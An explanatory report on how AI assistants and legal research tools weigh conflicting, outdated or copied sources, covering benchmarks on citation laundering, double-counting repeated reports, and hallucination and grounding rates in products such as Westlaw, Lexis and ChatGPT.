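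For the breach law, researchers could write both the old and new rules in statutory language and as explainers. They would attach an official label to the correct text in half of the trials and to the outdated text in the other half, with accurate dates on both. A model that always followed the official label would score 50%, no better than guessing, while one that read the dates correctly would score 100%. If researchers varied the wording in the same way, they could also test whether a model prefers a plain-language answer to the statute when the label and date stay the same.

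### When is a name good evidence?

An assistant is often right to trust a source because of its type, especially in law, where a statute is a better authority on a rule's wording than any commentator. But as *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out, parliament may have amended a bill before passing it, so an assistant that relies on an official document about the bill still has to check the final law.

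On most factual questions, a source's status doesn't make its claims true, but it can be evidence that they are. Suppose official pages on some subject are right 95% of the time and blogs 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. An official page and a blog disagree, and one of them is right. The chance that it is the official page is

(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.23

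or about 83%. With nothing else to go on, an assistant should choose the official page. It would still be wrong about one time in six, which is a lot if it could have settled the matter by checking the date on each page.

Trusting a source's name seems reasonable mainly when the name stands in for something the assistant can't find out, such as how carefully a journal reviewed a paper. Relying on the name instead of what is written on the page is a poor shortcut. An agent makes this mistake if it can see two retailers' prices but picks one because it is usually cheap.

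Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, propose a standard that gives a source's name a more limited role. When sources conflict, the answer should show which source supports which claim, then weigh the sources' authority, recency and internal consistency. Under this standard, an old official page doesn't automatically outweigh a recent post that quotes the amendment.

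Even a good official record can make a model check less carefully. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested language models that check whether a cited document is still in force. The models had the texts and the publisher's record of which documents had replaced which. When the record was correct, they did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted some replacements from the record, the models missed markedly more of them than they did with the texts alone, usually without comment, even though the record showed only that no replacement had been recorded. Labelling the record as unverified or incomplete returned three of the four models most of the way to their performance with the texts alone, including the false alarms.

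An assistant may find section 1798.82 on an official site with no note of an amendment, while a recent law-firm post mentions a new act. The assistant should look up the act rather than dismiss the post just because a statute outranks a blog.

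## Can assistants tell repeated claims from independent evidence?

An assistant shouldn't count five law-firm posts that give California's old deadline as five independent pieces of evidence against the current statute, because they may all rely on one summary from 2024. Some models account for this when the citations between the pages are visible. Many cheaper models treat each repetition as further support, sometimes even when they can correctly identify the pages' common source.

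### How much another report is worth

If a claim has an initial probability of 50%, its odds are 1 to 1. Each report of the claim from a source that is right about yes-or-no questions 80% of the time multiplies those odds by 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. Three independent reports therefore raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of 64/65, or about 98.5%.

If two of the three reports are copies of the third, they would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the probability at 80%. An assistant that mistakes the copies for independent reports would put its chance of being wrong at 1.5%, when it is 20%.

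Most real reports are somewhere in between, because their writers share some sources and not others. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors. If the errors of any two reports have a correlation of *ρ*, then *k* reports are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.5, three reports are worth 1.5. In the example above, that would raise the odds to 4<sup>1.5</sup>, or 8 to 1, and the probability to about 89%. More reports soon stop helping. At that correlation, even a thousand of them are worth slightly less than two independent reports, which would give 94%.

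The same reasoning applies to people. Sperber et al. (2010) argue that wide acceptance of an idea is a good reason to accept it only if people came to hold it independently. People often accept and pass on a claim with no clear source just because others do. Sperber et al. call this "an obvious circularity" and suggest we may notice it when it is blatant in conversation but miss it in beliefs that have spread through a whole society.

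Whether two reports are independent depends on the claim. If ten lawyers each read section 1798.82 and write that the deadline is 30 days, their agreement is good evidence of what the section says, since they are unlikely to have all misread it. If ten journalists each read the same drug trial and describe the same result, their agreement is likewise good evidence of the trial's reported result. But their articles add no evidence about whether the drug works beyond the trial itself.

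### Spotting copies from their mistakes

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, worked out how to detect copying that sources don't disclose. Their opening example has five websites listing the employers of five researchers. One site has all five right, while two others have copied from a site that has several wrong. A majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong because the copied errors outnumber the right answers.

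Their method relies on shared mistakes. A question has one right answer but many wrong ones, so two careful sites will often agree on the right answer without any copying, but will rarely make the same mistake. If each site is wrong with probability *ε* and there are *n* equally likely wrong answers, the chance that two independent sites give the same wrong answer is

*ε*<sup>2</sup> / *n*

If one site copies a share *c* of its entries from the other, the chance is

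*cε* + (1 − *c*)*ε*<sup>2</sup> / *n*

With *ε* = 0.2, *c* = 0.8 and *n* = 100, the chance that two sites share a mistake is 0.0004 if they are independent and 0.16 if one copies from the other. One shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 400. The chance that they share a right answer is 0.64 if they are independent and 0.768 if one copies, so a shared right answer multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

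Dong and colleagues compared ways of combining sources using data from 877 online bookstores that listed authors for 1,263 computer science books. They checked the results for 100 of the books against the covers. A simple vote among the stores got 71 right. Accounting for copying between stores increased this to 83, and accounting for both copying and each store's estimated accuracy increased it to 87. Estimating accuracy without accounting for copying got only 79. In simulations with many copiers, that method did worse than a simple vote because sites that copy each other's mistakes seem to confirm each other.

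An assistant can't easily use this method because it works by comparing many entries from the same pair of sites, and an assistant may have six pages that each answer one question. Sites can also make the same mistake without copying. Dong and colleagues point out that out-of-date values are more common than other wrong values, so two posts with California's old deadline may both be old. If both also gave the same misprinted section number, copying would be much more likely.

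*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) argues that reports don't generally reveal whether they share an origin. An assistant therefore has to look for other signs, such as links, dates and named sources.

### Paraphrases and split passages

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested whether models discount repetition when nothing in the text indicates it. The study introduced GroupQA, which pairs 1,635 yes-or-no questions on which websites disagree, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with 15,058 documents that argue for one side or the other. On 200 of the questions, Naphade gave each of four models up to ten passages opposing its initial answer. The passages either came from different documents or paraphrased a single document.

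All four models changed their answers more often when given the paraphrases than when given distinct documents. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rates were 69.8% and 62.9% of questions, and the gap for the other three was between 6 and 12 percentage points. With one or two passages, distinct documents had more effect on Llama, but paraphrases overtook them as the number of passages grew.

Part of this gap may arise because the paraphrases, which a language model wrote, were clearer than ordinary web pages. Naphade also left out web addresses and dates, so the models had little besides the wording to judge by. All four models are now old. Still, the result is a bad sign for assistants that read rewritten versions of the same press release.

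Repetition had less effect when the models first saw one passage on each side of the question. Llama then gave more weight to distinct documents, though smaller models sometimes still favoured paraphrases. A single page that disagrees may therefore make a model less susceptible to repetition, but it isn't a reliable safeguard. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, models favoured a repeated social media claim over a conflicting government source.

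Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) found in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* that one source can also look like several when a RAG system splits a page into passages. They gave four small open models the same 160 words from one source, either as a single record or as four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. A developer could avoid much of this effect by rejoining passages from the same page before the model reads them.

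### Stronger models and longer searches

Some newer models do distinguish repeated claims from independent evidence. In *GraphEcho*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models invented claims backed by one study, by five descriptions of that study, or by five separate studies. GPT-5-mini gave the claims an average probability of 76% with one study, 72% with five descriptions of it and 80% with five studies. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, gave 88%, 95% and 95%, so it treated the repeated descriptions almost exactly like new studies.

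GPT-5-mini did much worse when it had to find the evidence itself. Wang and colleagues let it take up to six steps through a network that linked each claim to one supporting and one opposing study, so the right verdict was "mixed". When they added four more routes to the supporting study, the model's accuracy fell by 62 percentage points and it reached a much smaller share of the separate studies. An agent can thus use up its search on repeated evidence, even if it would have judged the full evidence well.

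Training Qwen3-4B to avoid repeats raised its accuracy on the invented claims by 41.5 points, but the model also learned to stop after about two steps. When there were six separate studies to find, it reached only about a third of them.

The model's memory may also be a copy of the same claim. If its training data included posts with California's old deadline, its recollection of that deadline is not independent evidence that the posts are right. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a source's mistake more readily when they already find that answer plausible. An assistant is therefore especially prone to accept an outdated rule that matches what it learned in training.

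### Citation laundering

Citation laundering means presenting a claim as well established because many pages repeat it, when all of them depend on one weak origin. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) measures this with 100 invented claims that no model could know from training. Each claim comes with five web pages, and each page shows which of the others it cites. Every chain of citations leads back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum guess, an unsourced wiki edit or a piece of satire.

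One claim was that an alloy called Karneth bronze melts at 924°C. Four pages, including an encyclopedia and a trade news site, described the figure as well established or used similar wording. All four cited a blog by a hobbyist who had never taken a clean temperature reading and offered the number as a hunch. GPT-4o-mini told the user that the figure was well established because multiple sources documented it.

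A model that doubted everything would do well on these claims, so 96 of them also had a sound version. The sound version for Karneth bronze included a laboratory's measurement and a certified registry entry, neither of which cited the other. Jiao and colleagues asked 12 models to answer each question and say how well established the answer was. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each answer presented the claim as an established fact. Five volunteers checked a sample of 72 answers, and their majority verdict on that point matched GPT-4.1-mini's every time.

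Seven models presented 29% to 96% of the weak claims as established. The other five did so for 0% to 5% but still accepted 79% to 100% of the sound claims, so they weren't just cautious about every claim. Among the six models with the highest rates, 79% of the answers that endorsed a weak claim cited agreement among several sources as a reason.

When a page carried an editor's note saying that the figure was unverified and came from one unsupported source, none of the seven models with high rates endorsed more than 4% of the claims. They could evidently act on a warning, but without one they often didn't draw the same conclusion from the citations and the original source's text.

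### Changing only the links

In LaunderBench, the wording of a weak original source often shows that it is weak, as with the hobbyist's blog. A model could reject the claim because of that wording, without detecting that the other pages had copied it. Jiao and colleagues therefore built 100 pairs of page sets in which every page had the same neutral style. The two sets in each pair differed only in two citation links, so that all the pages depended on a single registry entry in one set and on two separate entries in the other.

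The table gives the percentage of claims that each model presented as established in both tests.

| Model | Weak claims | Sound claims | Links lead to one origin | Links lead to two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 100 | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53 | 97 | 76 | 69 |
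| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5 | 100 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 100 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 79 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 50 |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus changed their answers decisively when the links changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Jiao and colleagues tested separately, did too, accepting 18% of claims with one origin and 99% of claims with two. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet had done very well on the original weak claims but accepted most of the claims with one origin.

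In another version of the test, the researchers changed the registry entries into personal notes whose writer admitted to guessing. No model then accepted more than 4% of the claims, whether the links led to one note or two. This shows that Haiku and Sonnet had been responding to how reliable the origin seemed, and that they can recognise a weak origin when its writer admits the weakness. On the web, that would help with a candid blogger but not with a content farm that states its guess as fact.

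The links test measures whether a model takes account of shared origins at all, not whether a single origin is good enough. A model that accepts one registry entry isn't necessarily making a mistake, since the entry may be perfectly good evidence and many facts have only one proper record. For a legal rule, a single origin is usually enough. Every accurate post about California's deadline depends on section 1798.82, and a second independent statute would add nothing.

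### Knowing the origin is weak and saying so

A model may endorse a weak claim because it can't work out where the claim came from, or because it can but doesn't use that knowledge in its answer. To distinguish these two causes, Jiao and colleagues asked models directly what kind of source each claim rested on. GPT-4o correctly labelled 97 of the 100 weak claims, but it had presented 72 of them as established in its ordinary answers.

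They also gave GPT-4o-mini, which had endorsed the most weak claims, increasing amounts of help on 30 of them:

- With a full list of which page cited which, it still endorsed 22.
- With the origins picked out for it, it endorsed 6.
- With its own earlier diagnosis in a structured record, it endorsed 4.
- With a verdict on the type of source, it endorsed none.

Giving a model more information about citations doesn't guarantee a better answer. GPT-4o-mini did best when it received a conclusion it could apply directly.

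Summaries can omit a model's judgment that a source is weak. In many research systems, one model reads the pages and writes a briefing, and a second model call writes the answer without seeing the pages. When GPT-4o did both jobs, 76 of its 100 answers presented the weak claim as established. It had usually identified the claim's origin as weak but left this out of its prose briefing. When the briefing also included GPT-4o's own label for the source, the number fell to 3.

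### Judging provenance once

As a remedy, Jiao and colleagues propose having one capable model judge provenance, meaning the chain of texts behind a claim, and pass a fixed verdict to other models. In their test, Claude Opus read the pages, wrote a short briefing and filled in a record of whether the claim rested on independent primary sources, a single unverified origin or circular reporting. Four cheaper models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) then answered from the briefing and the record.

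Each of the four cheaper models endorsed none of the 100 weak claims and all 96 sound ones. The record worked equally well when software turned it into a fixed English sentence. When Opus instead explained the sourcing in its own words, the four models still rejected every weak claim, but their combined endorsements of sound claims fell from 384 to 344 because Opus sometimes added doubts that went beyond its verdict.

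These perfect scores show only that the cheaper models followed the label, which they nearly always did even when it was wrong. Jiao and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge of provenance, and it wrongly labelled 41 of the 100 weak claims as independently supported. The four answering models endorsed the claim in 159 of the resulting 164 cases, and in none of the 236 cases where the label was right. A company that adopts this design needs to test its judge carefully, because the answering models won't catch the judge's mistakes.

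That test has to include sound claims as well as weak ones. Mistral-7B, a small open model, labelled all 100 weak claims correctly but recognised only 1 of the 96 sound ones. Using it as a judge would stop citation laundering, but it would also make the assistant doubt nearly every sound claim.

The design also makes less sense as cheap models improve. GPT-5-mini judged weak claims as well as Opus did, but it also endorsed none of them when it answered directly. A company that already uses such a model could let it read the pages and write the answer. Passing on a verdict is more useful when several answers depend on the same claim, or when someone wants to check the judgement later. Jiao and colleagues tested only one claim at a time, so they don't know how well the design would work for a long report with dozens of claims.

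### Why "count each source once" can backfire

A simpler approach would be to tell a model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested this with an invented yes-or-no fact and three reports from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. In the prompt, the researchers told the model how strongly errors in reports from the same source were correlated, so they could calculate the correct probability exactly.

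When the reports were exact copies, the instruction was right, and it made Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates more accurate. But in one version of the test, the reports from each source shared only a label, so all six were independent evidence. Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5's and GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates were almost exactly right in this version. When given the instruction, both models followed it in all 744 cases. They used only two of the six reports, and their estimates were about 21 percentage points from the correct probability in a typical case.

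The same could happen with real publishers. A health agency may publish two separate trials, and an assistant that counted the agency once would ignore one of them. It should group pages by the evidence they rely on for the claim rather than by publisher. That takes more work, and on the web nobody tells the assistant how correlated the sources are.

### What happens on the real web

LaunderBench uses invented claims, and every page shows its citations. Web pages often omit citations, so an assistant would first have to work out who copied whom. Jiao and colleagues didn't test that step, and their study can't show how common citation laundering is on the web. The percentages also depend on which claims are tested. When o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote new sets of claims, the average endorsement rate for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67% to 31% on one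 new set and 39% on the other. The five models that had endorsed few or none of the original claims endorsed none in either new set.

The researchers also collected 20 real cases of false or unsupported claims that had spread by copying, including the hoax that Alan MacMasters invented the electric toaster. When GPT-4o-mini was given only pages that repeated the claim, it presented 12 of the 20 as established, while Claude Opus presented 1. Adding a page that explained where the claim came from reduced GPT-4o-mini's count to 1. The researchers picked the cases by hand, and Opus sometimes drew on prior knowledge that a claim had been debunked, so its result is weak evidence of how well it would handle unfamiliar claims.

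For ten of these cases, they instead added the unsourced Wikipedia edit in which the claim had first appeared. GPT-4o-mini still presented seven of the ten claims as established, the same number as before, and treated the edit as another source that agreed. An assistant therefore needs to recognise the origin of a claim as well as find it.

Assistants can be more likely to endorse a repeated claim when they don't find its original source. In a small trial with 30 invented claims, GPT-4o-mini endorsed 2 when the pages included the original source, which expressed doubt, and 23 when they included only confident copies. Claude Haiku's endorsements rose from 0 to 5. If four pages all cite the same blog, the assistant should open the blog before calling the claim well established.

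## How well do legal research tools ground answers in statutes and cases?

Legal research tools now mostly cite statutes and judgments that exist. Their more common errors are misstating a judgment and leaving out a rule the user needed. On a strict benchmark in November 2026, the best general model answered 56% of legal research questions completely and with valid sources. The companies behind Westlaw and Lexis, the dominant legal databases in the US, have mostly stayed out of recent independent tests, so it is hard to tell whether subscribers still get better sourcing.

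### Closed databases and the open web

A tool built on Westlaw or Lexis searches the publisher's collection, which includes both the law and a lot of commentary. Thomson Reuters' *AI legal research comparison for small law firms* describes its assistant, CoCounsel Legal, as drawing on Westlaw's primary law, selected secondary sources and headnotes (editors' short summaries of the points of law in a case).

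Magesh, Surani and colleagues explain in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) that Ask Practical Law AI, an older product, searched only commentary articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not statutes or cases.

A general assistant such as ChatGPT searches the open web, where most American statutes and many judgments are free on official sites, Justia, or CourtListener, a non-profit database of court opinions. It usually can't access subscription treatises or publishers' notes, but it does find law-firm posts and forum threads that a closed database mostly excludes. General assistants and closed-database tools therefore differ more in the commentary they can access than in the law.

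Buyers can't always find out which sources a closed tool uses. LLRX's *Evaluating Generative AI for Legal Research* notes that even when a database publishes its coverage, it may not be clear which of those materials the AI can access. The two designs are also starting to mix. Thomson Reuters, a competitor of Lexis, claims that Lexis's deep research mode works only when the user selects web sources, though this may be out of date.

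### What a citator can tell you

The text of a judgment stays the same after a higher court overrules it. Lawyers therefore use a citator, which lists the later documents that cite a case and labels how later courts treated it. Westlaw's citator is KeyCite and Lexis's is Shepard's. A red flag in KeyCite means a case is no longer good law on at least one point. The case may still be good law on others, so the lawyer has to read the later decision to see which points it affects.

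An assistant can misdescribe a case even when a citator shows that the case is still good law. In one of Magesh and colleagues' tests, Lexis+ AI presented a rule about car searches from *Arturo D.* as good law. It cited *People v. Lopez* in support, but *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.* Checking the status of *Lopez* wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

A tool can also use a citator badly. Magesh and colleagues repeatedly saw Westlaw's assistant state a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected that it wrote the sentence first, then looked for citations and left out any case with a red flag. The user would then see an uncited sentence with no warning, even though the tool's own database had flagged the case.

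### The Stanford study and misgrounded answers

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, ran the first preregistered test of these products, publishing their questions and method before collecting the answers. The 202 questions included 80 on general legal research, 70 whose answers depended on place or time, 30 on simple facts about cases, and 22 that contained a false assumption. The researchers pasted each question into the products by hand between March and May 2024 and graded the answers themselves. A second grader who checked 48 answers without seeing the first grades agreed on 85% of them.

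"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" grades correctness and grounding separately. An answer is grounded if its key claims cite legal documents that support them, ungrounded if those claims have no citations, and misgrounded if a citation doesn't support the claim attached to it. The paper's example of a misgrounded answer is the true statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The paper also counts a citation as misgrounded if a court has overruled the case or if it comes from the wrong jurisdiction.

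An answer counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave a correct answer without citations.

| Tool (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. About 46% of its complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis.

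A tool can also misstate the law when the commentary it cites is up to date. Ask Practical Law AI was asked when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases. It described the standard as current law and cited three articles. All three discussed how the Supreme Court had overturned the decisions behind that standard, and one had "Overturning of Roe" in its title.

Retrieving the original didn't prevent such mistakes either. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations and poor retrieval to only 20%, so it often had a relevant case and misread it. For instance, it stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States*. In Lexis+ AI, poor retrieval was the bigger problem, contributing to 47% of hallucinations.

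### What the vendors objected to

Much of the dispute was about what "hallucination" means. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. After the tests, it released a new version and explained that it was promising hallucination-free linked citations, not perfection. That can be true if it means every link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues replied that by this standard, a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question and still count as hallucination-free.

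Thomson Reuters turned down three requests from the researchers to test Westlaw's assistant, so the first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI. The company granted access after the results were published. Westlaw's assistant was the stronger product, but it hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, partly because its longer answers contained more claims that could be wrong.

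A fairer complaint is that the questions were unusually hard. The researchers chose them to test the marketing claims, and they say their rates aren't an estimate for everyday use.

The products have changed since 2024, but the figures are still cited. Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Legal Research Bench* that commercial tools "still hallucinate on 17 to 33 percent of queries". They cite the 2025 journal version of the Stanford study, which makes the tests look a year newer than they are. The tests also don't measure how the tools perform in 2026.

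### The Vals study of October 2025

In *VLAIR* (2025), Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, compared ChatGPT with three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss supplied 200 questions on US law, with reference answers. Lawyers from a separate firm answered the same questions within two weeks, using any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had produced them. At least two graders marked each answer, and a third checked any score of zero.

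If *A*, *S* and *P* are the percentage scores for accuracy, authoritativeness (the quality of the cited sources) and appropriateness (clarity and presentation), the overall score is

0.5*A* + 0.4*S* + 0.1*P*

A clear and entirely correct answer with no valid source therefore scores 60%.

*AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*, an article on Legal.io, reported overall scores of 78% for Counsel Stack, 77% for Alexi, 76% for Midpage, 74% for ChatGPT and 69% for the lawyers. ChatGPT matched the specialist tools' average of 80% on accuracy, but the specialists averaged 6 points higher on authoritativeness. Authoritativeness makes up 40% of the overall score, so better sources account for 2.4 points of the specialists' 3-point average lead over ChatGPT. Tara Waters, who led the project, said that ChatGPT tended to rely on general web pages instead of finding the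 statute or case.

ChatGPT had the better sources in one category, questions that needed very recent information. Vals thinks this is because ChatGPT searches the web by default, while legal products often restrict themselves to their own databases.

The lawyers scored low partly because they wrote short answers, which Vals noted sometimes left out points in the reference answer, but they got fewer zeros than the AI tools.

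The study probably makes all the tools look better at choosing sources than they are, because the questions told them where to look. One question, about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker", ended with the typical instruction "Search California primary law to answer this question". The lawyers saw at once that it concerned securities, but some of the AI tools still searched real estate law. Lawyers scored 100% on the question, and the AI tools scored between 3% and 80%.

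The Vals study also has a selection problem because vendors could withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. Vals also discloses that one or more participants were its customers.

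### One question about 50 states

A single question in the study asked about the law of all 50 states, and the AI tools and lawyers all struggled with it. Counsel Stack timed out. Alexi didn't try to find the primary law in every state and gave an incomplete summary of a secondary source. ChatGPT and the lawyers gave correct and complete answers, but they mainly cited a few public sources that the graders didn't consider authoritative.

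A sample question in the report's appendix looks like the same one, though Vals doesn't say so. The question is how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer is three "as of March 2025" (Colorado, Maryland and New York), with a note that Colorado's scheme would end on 1 July 2025. Vals collected the answers in the first three weeks of July, when the right number was two. ChatGPT named the two remaining states and cited only an article. None of the specialist tools mentioned Colorado.

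The lawyers scored 55% on this sample question. Under the formula, a fully correct answer with no valid source and half marks for presentation would get that score, though other combinations would too.

ChatGPT was right because the article it used was apparently up to date. An equally careful article from the spring would have led it to answer three, and the user could not have told from the form of the answer that it was out of date. The missing statutes matter because the user needs them to check whether the answer is still true. Even the law firm's reference answer needed this check, since the web address it gives for Maryland's statute leads to a 2005 edition of the code.

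Citing the two statutes wouldn't have been enough either, because the answer "two" also implies that the other 48 states have no such law. To confirm that, the user needs a search of every state's code or a survey by someone who has done one.

### When the official survey missed the law

The US Department of Labor publishes a 200-page survey of state unemployment insurance laws every year, which takes its lawyers over six months to compile. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) turned the survey into 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a state has a certain rule. They used these questions to test the 50-state survey tools in Westlaw and Lexis, along with STARA, a research system that some of the team helped build. STARA goes through a state's code section by section and attaches the definitions and cross-references that each section depends on.

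Westlaw's tool answered 58% of the questions correctly and Lexis's answered 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the rules in the survey, but only half of its "yes" answers were right. Lexis's tool found only 29% of the rules, and 69% of its "yes" answers were right. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the context, which may have lowered its score.

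STARA was 83% accurate when measured against a survey of state laws by government lawyers. On 181 questions, it reported a state rule that the survey didn't list, so the researchers read the statutes. STARA was right in 135 of these cases. For example, the lawyers had missed a West Virginia section that allows the state to recover overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. With these corrections, STARA's accuracy rises to 92%.

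Afane and colleagues checked the commercial tools' apparent mistakes on only three kinds of question. On those questions, 5 of the 47 Westlaw "yes" answers that had been marked wrong were right, as were 3 of Lexis's 8. The commercial tools' scores are therefore probably a little too low, but not by enough to close the gap with STARA.

The survey is among the most trustworthy secondary sources because government lawyers write it and update it every year. An assistant that favours official sites would readily accept it. But the survey doesn't cite the underlying statutes, so a reader can't easily spot an omission.

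The survey was the better source on some points. It covers regulations and agency policy, under which Utah, Oregon and Nevada accept part-time job searches. STARA missed these three states because it used only statutes. It also reported a Michigan formula for benefit years that began before October 2000, because the formula is still printed in the code. An assistant could therefore quote the current code accurately and still give a rule that no longer applies to new claims.

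### General models with a case-law search

Drozdov and colleagues at Vals tested a compromise between the two designs. They gave general models web search, a page-reading tool and access to CourtListener, but no commercial database. Fifteen practising lawyers wrote and reviewed 413 questions, spending about four hours on each. Each question had a list of points that a correct answer had to contain, including the authorities it had to cite.

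An answer passed only if it contained every required point and all its links worked and led to the authorities it named. With nine required points, roughly the average, a tool that got each one right 90% of the time would pass only 39% of the questions (0.9<sup>9</sup>) if its errors were independent. GPT-5.4 graded the answers. In a trial, it agreed with the majority of three lawyers on 87% of the points, slightly more often than the individual lawyers did.

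Among 13 models released between February and June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing 42.9% of the questions. It earned 85% of the available credit when partial answers counted. Without tools it passed only 8.7%, so most of its success came from looking up the law.

Models that searched more didn't necessarily give better answers. Claude Opus 4.8 made about 29 tool calls per question, split about evenly among case-law search, web search and reading. Kimi K2.6 made 112 per question, most of them web searches, and passed 15.5% of the questions. On one sample question, about who bears the loss when leased refrigerated trailers break down, Kimi K2.6 made every required point but failed because it cited nothing. Grok 4.3 never searched the case law and earned three quarters of the credit.

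In 4.3% of all runs, the answer contained every required point but failed the link check. This figure is a poor measure of misgrounded answers, because the check tests only whether a link leads to the named authority, not whether that authority supports each sentence.

The models did worst on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting decisions, passing 20.4% of these and 29.9% of the rest. Questions about whether a rule was still good law were no harder than average. The models passed 28.7% of them, even without access to the citators KeyCite and Shepard's. This doesn't prove that a citator is unnecessary, because the questions differ in other ways, but a model can evidently often find the later case by searching for it.

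Newer models do better. Vals AI's public leaderboard, *Legal Research Bench* (2026), covers 208 of the questions. On 5 November, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 55.8%, one question ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The leading models passed 70% to 80% of the health law questions but only 32% to 45% of the family law questions.

Nobody seems to have tested the current versions of CoCounsel or Lexis on these questions. In February 2025, a panel of law librarians compared three legal platforms, including Westlaw's and Lexis's. They found the answers competent but sometimes inconsistent and recommended treating them as a starting point, according to LawSites' *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025). No similar test of the deep research products of 2026 appears to be public.

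### Mistakes that survive a citation check

Thomson Reuters tested its own tool, CoCounsel, on 50 tasks that would each take a lawyer about six hours. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experienced lawyers preferred CoCounsel's work to the expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks. This is weak evidence of how CoCounsel compares with anything else, because the company wrote the tasks, chose the measure and gave no rival's score.

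Alexander calls a real citation that doesn't support its claim potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because everything about it looks right. The company's test counts such citations separately from invented ones. Magesh and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2024, after a Thomson Reuters executive had seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented authorities. Alexander doesn't say how often CoCounsel cites real sources that don't support its claims.

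Citation-checking software also struggles to catch citations that misrepresent real cases. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in legal briefs. The system that caught the most found 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The checkers reliably found cases that didn't exist, but not passages that misrepresented what a real case said. If lawyers rely on such software, invented cases will disappear from their filings first, and misgrounded citations will remain.

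*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. We can't calculate an error rate from the tracker because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. Subscribing to a legal research tool doesn't protect a lawyer who doesn't read the sources. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings by someone who admitted relying on a Westlaw AI tool for points of law without checking them.

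### How often do assistants cite law firms?

No one seems to have published a count of how often assistants cite law-firm posts when asked what the law is. The nearest figures come from marketing agencies and mostly concern finding a lawyer. IPS News' *Two Thirds of the Time, an AI Assistant Cites the Party Selling* reports that 67% of 236 citations in searches for a lawyer to hire went to law firms' own sites. JD Supra's *Are Your Law Firm Practice Group Pages AI-Friendly?* found that 13 of the 25 pages ChatGPT cited most for prompts about the best lawyers were firms' practice pages. Neither figure shows that assistants prefer commentary to statutes.

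DNHQ's *AI Overviews in Legal (Australia, 2026)* (2026) counts the sites cited in Google's AI summaries for Australian legal searches. Three state legal aid services were among the five most-cited sites, and Reddit had more citations than any single law firm. But the top ten sites received only about 19% of citations, and hundreds of firms with a few citations each could make up a large part of the rest. Legal aid sites are mostly commentary, even though public bodies run them.

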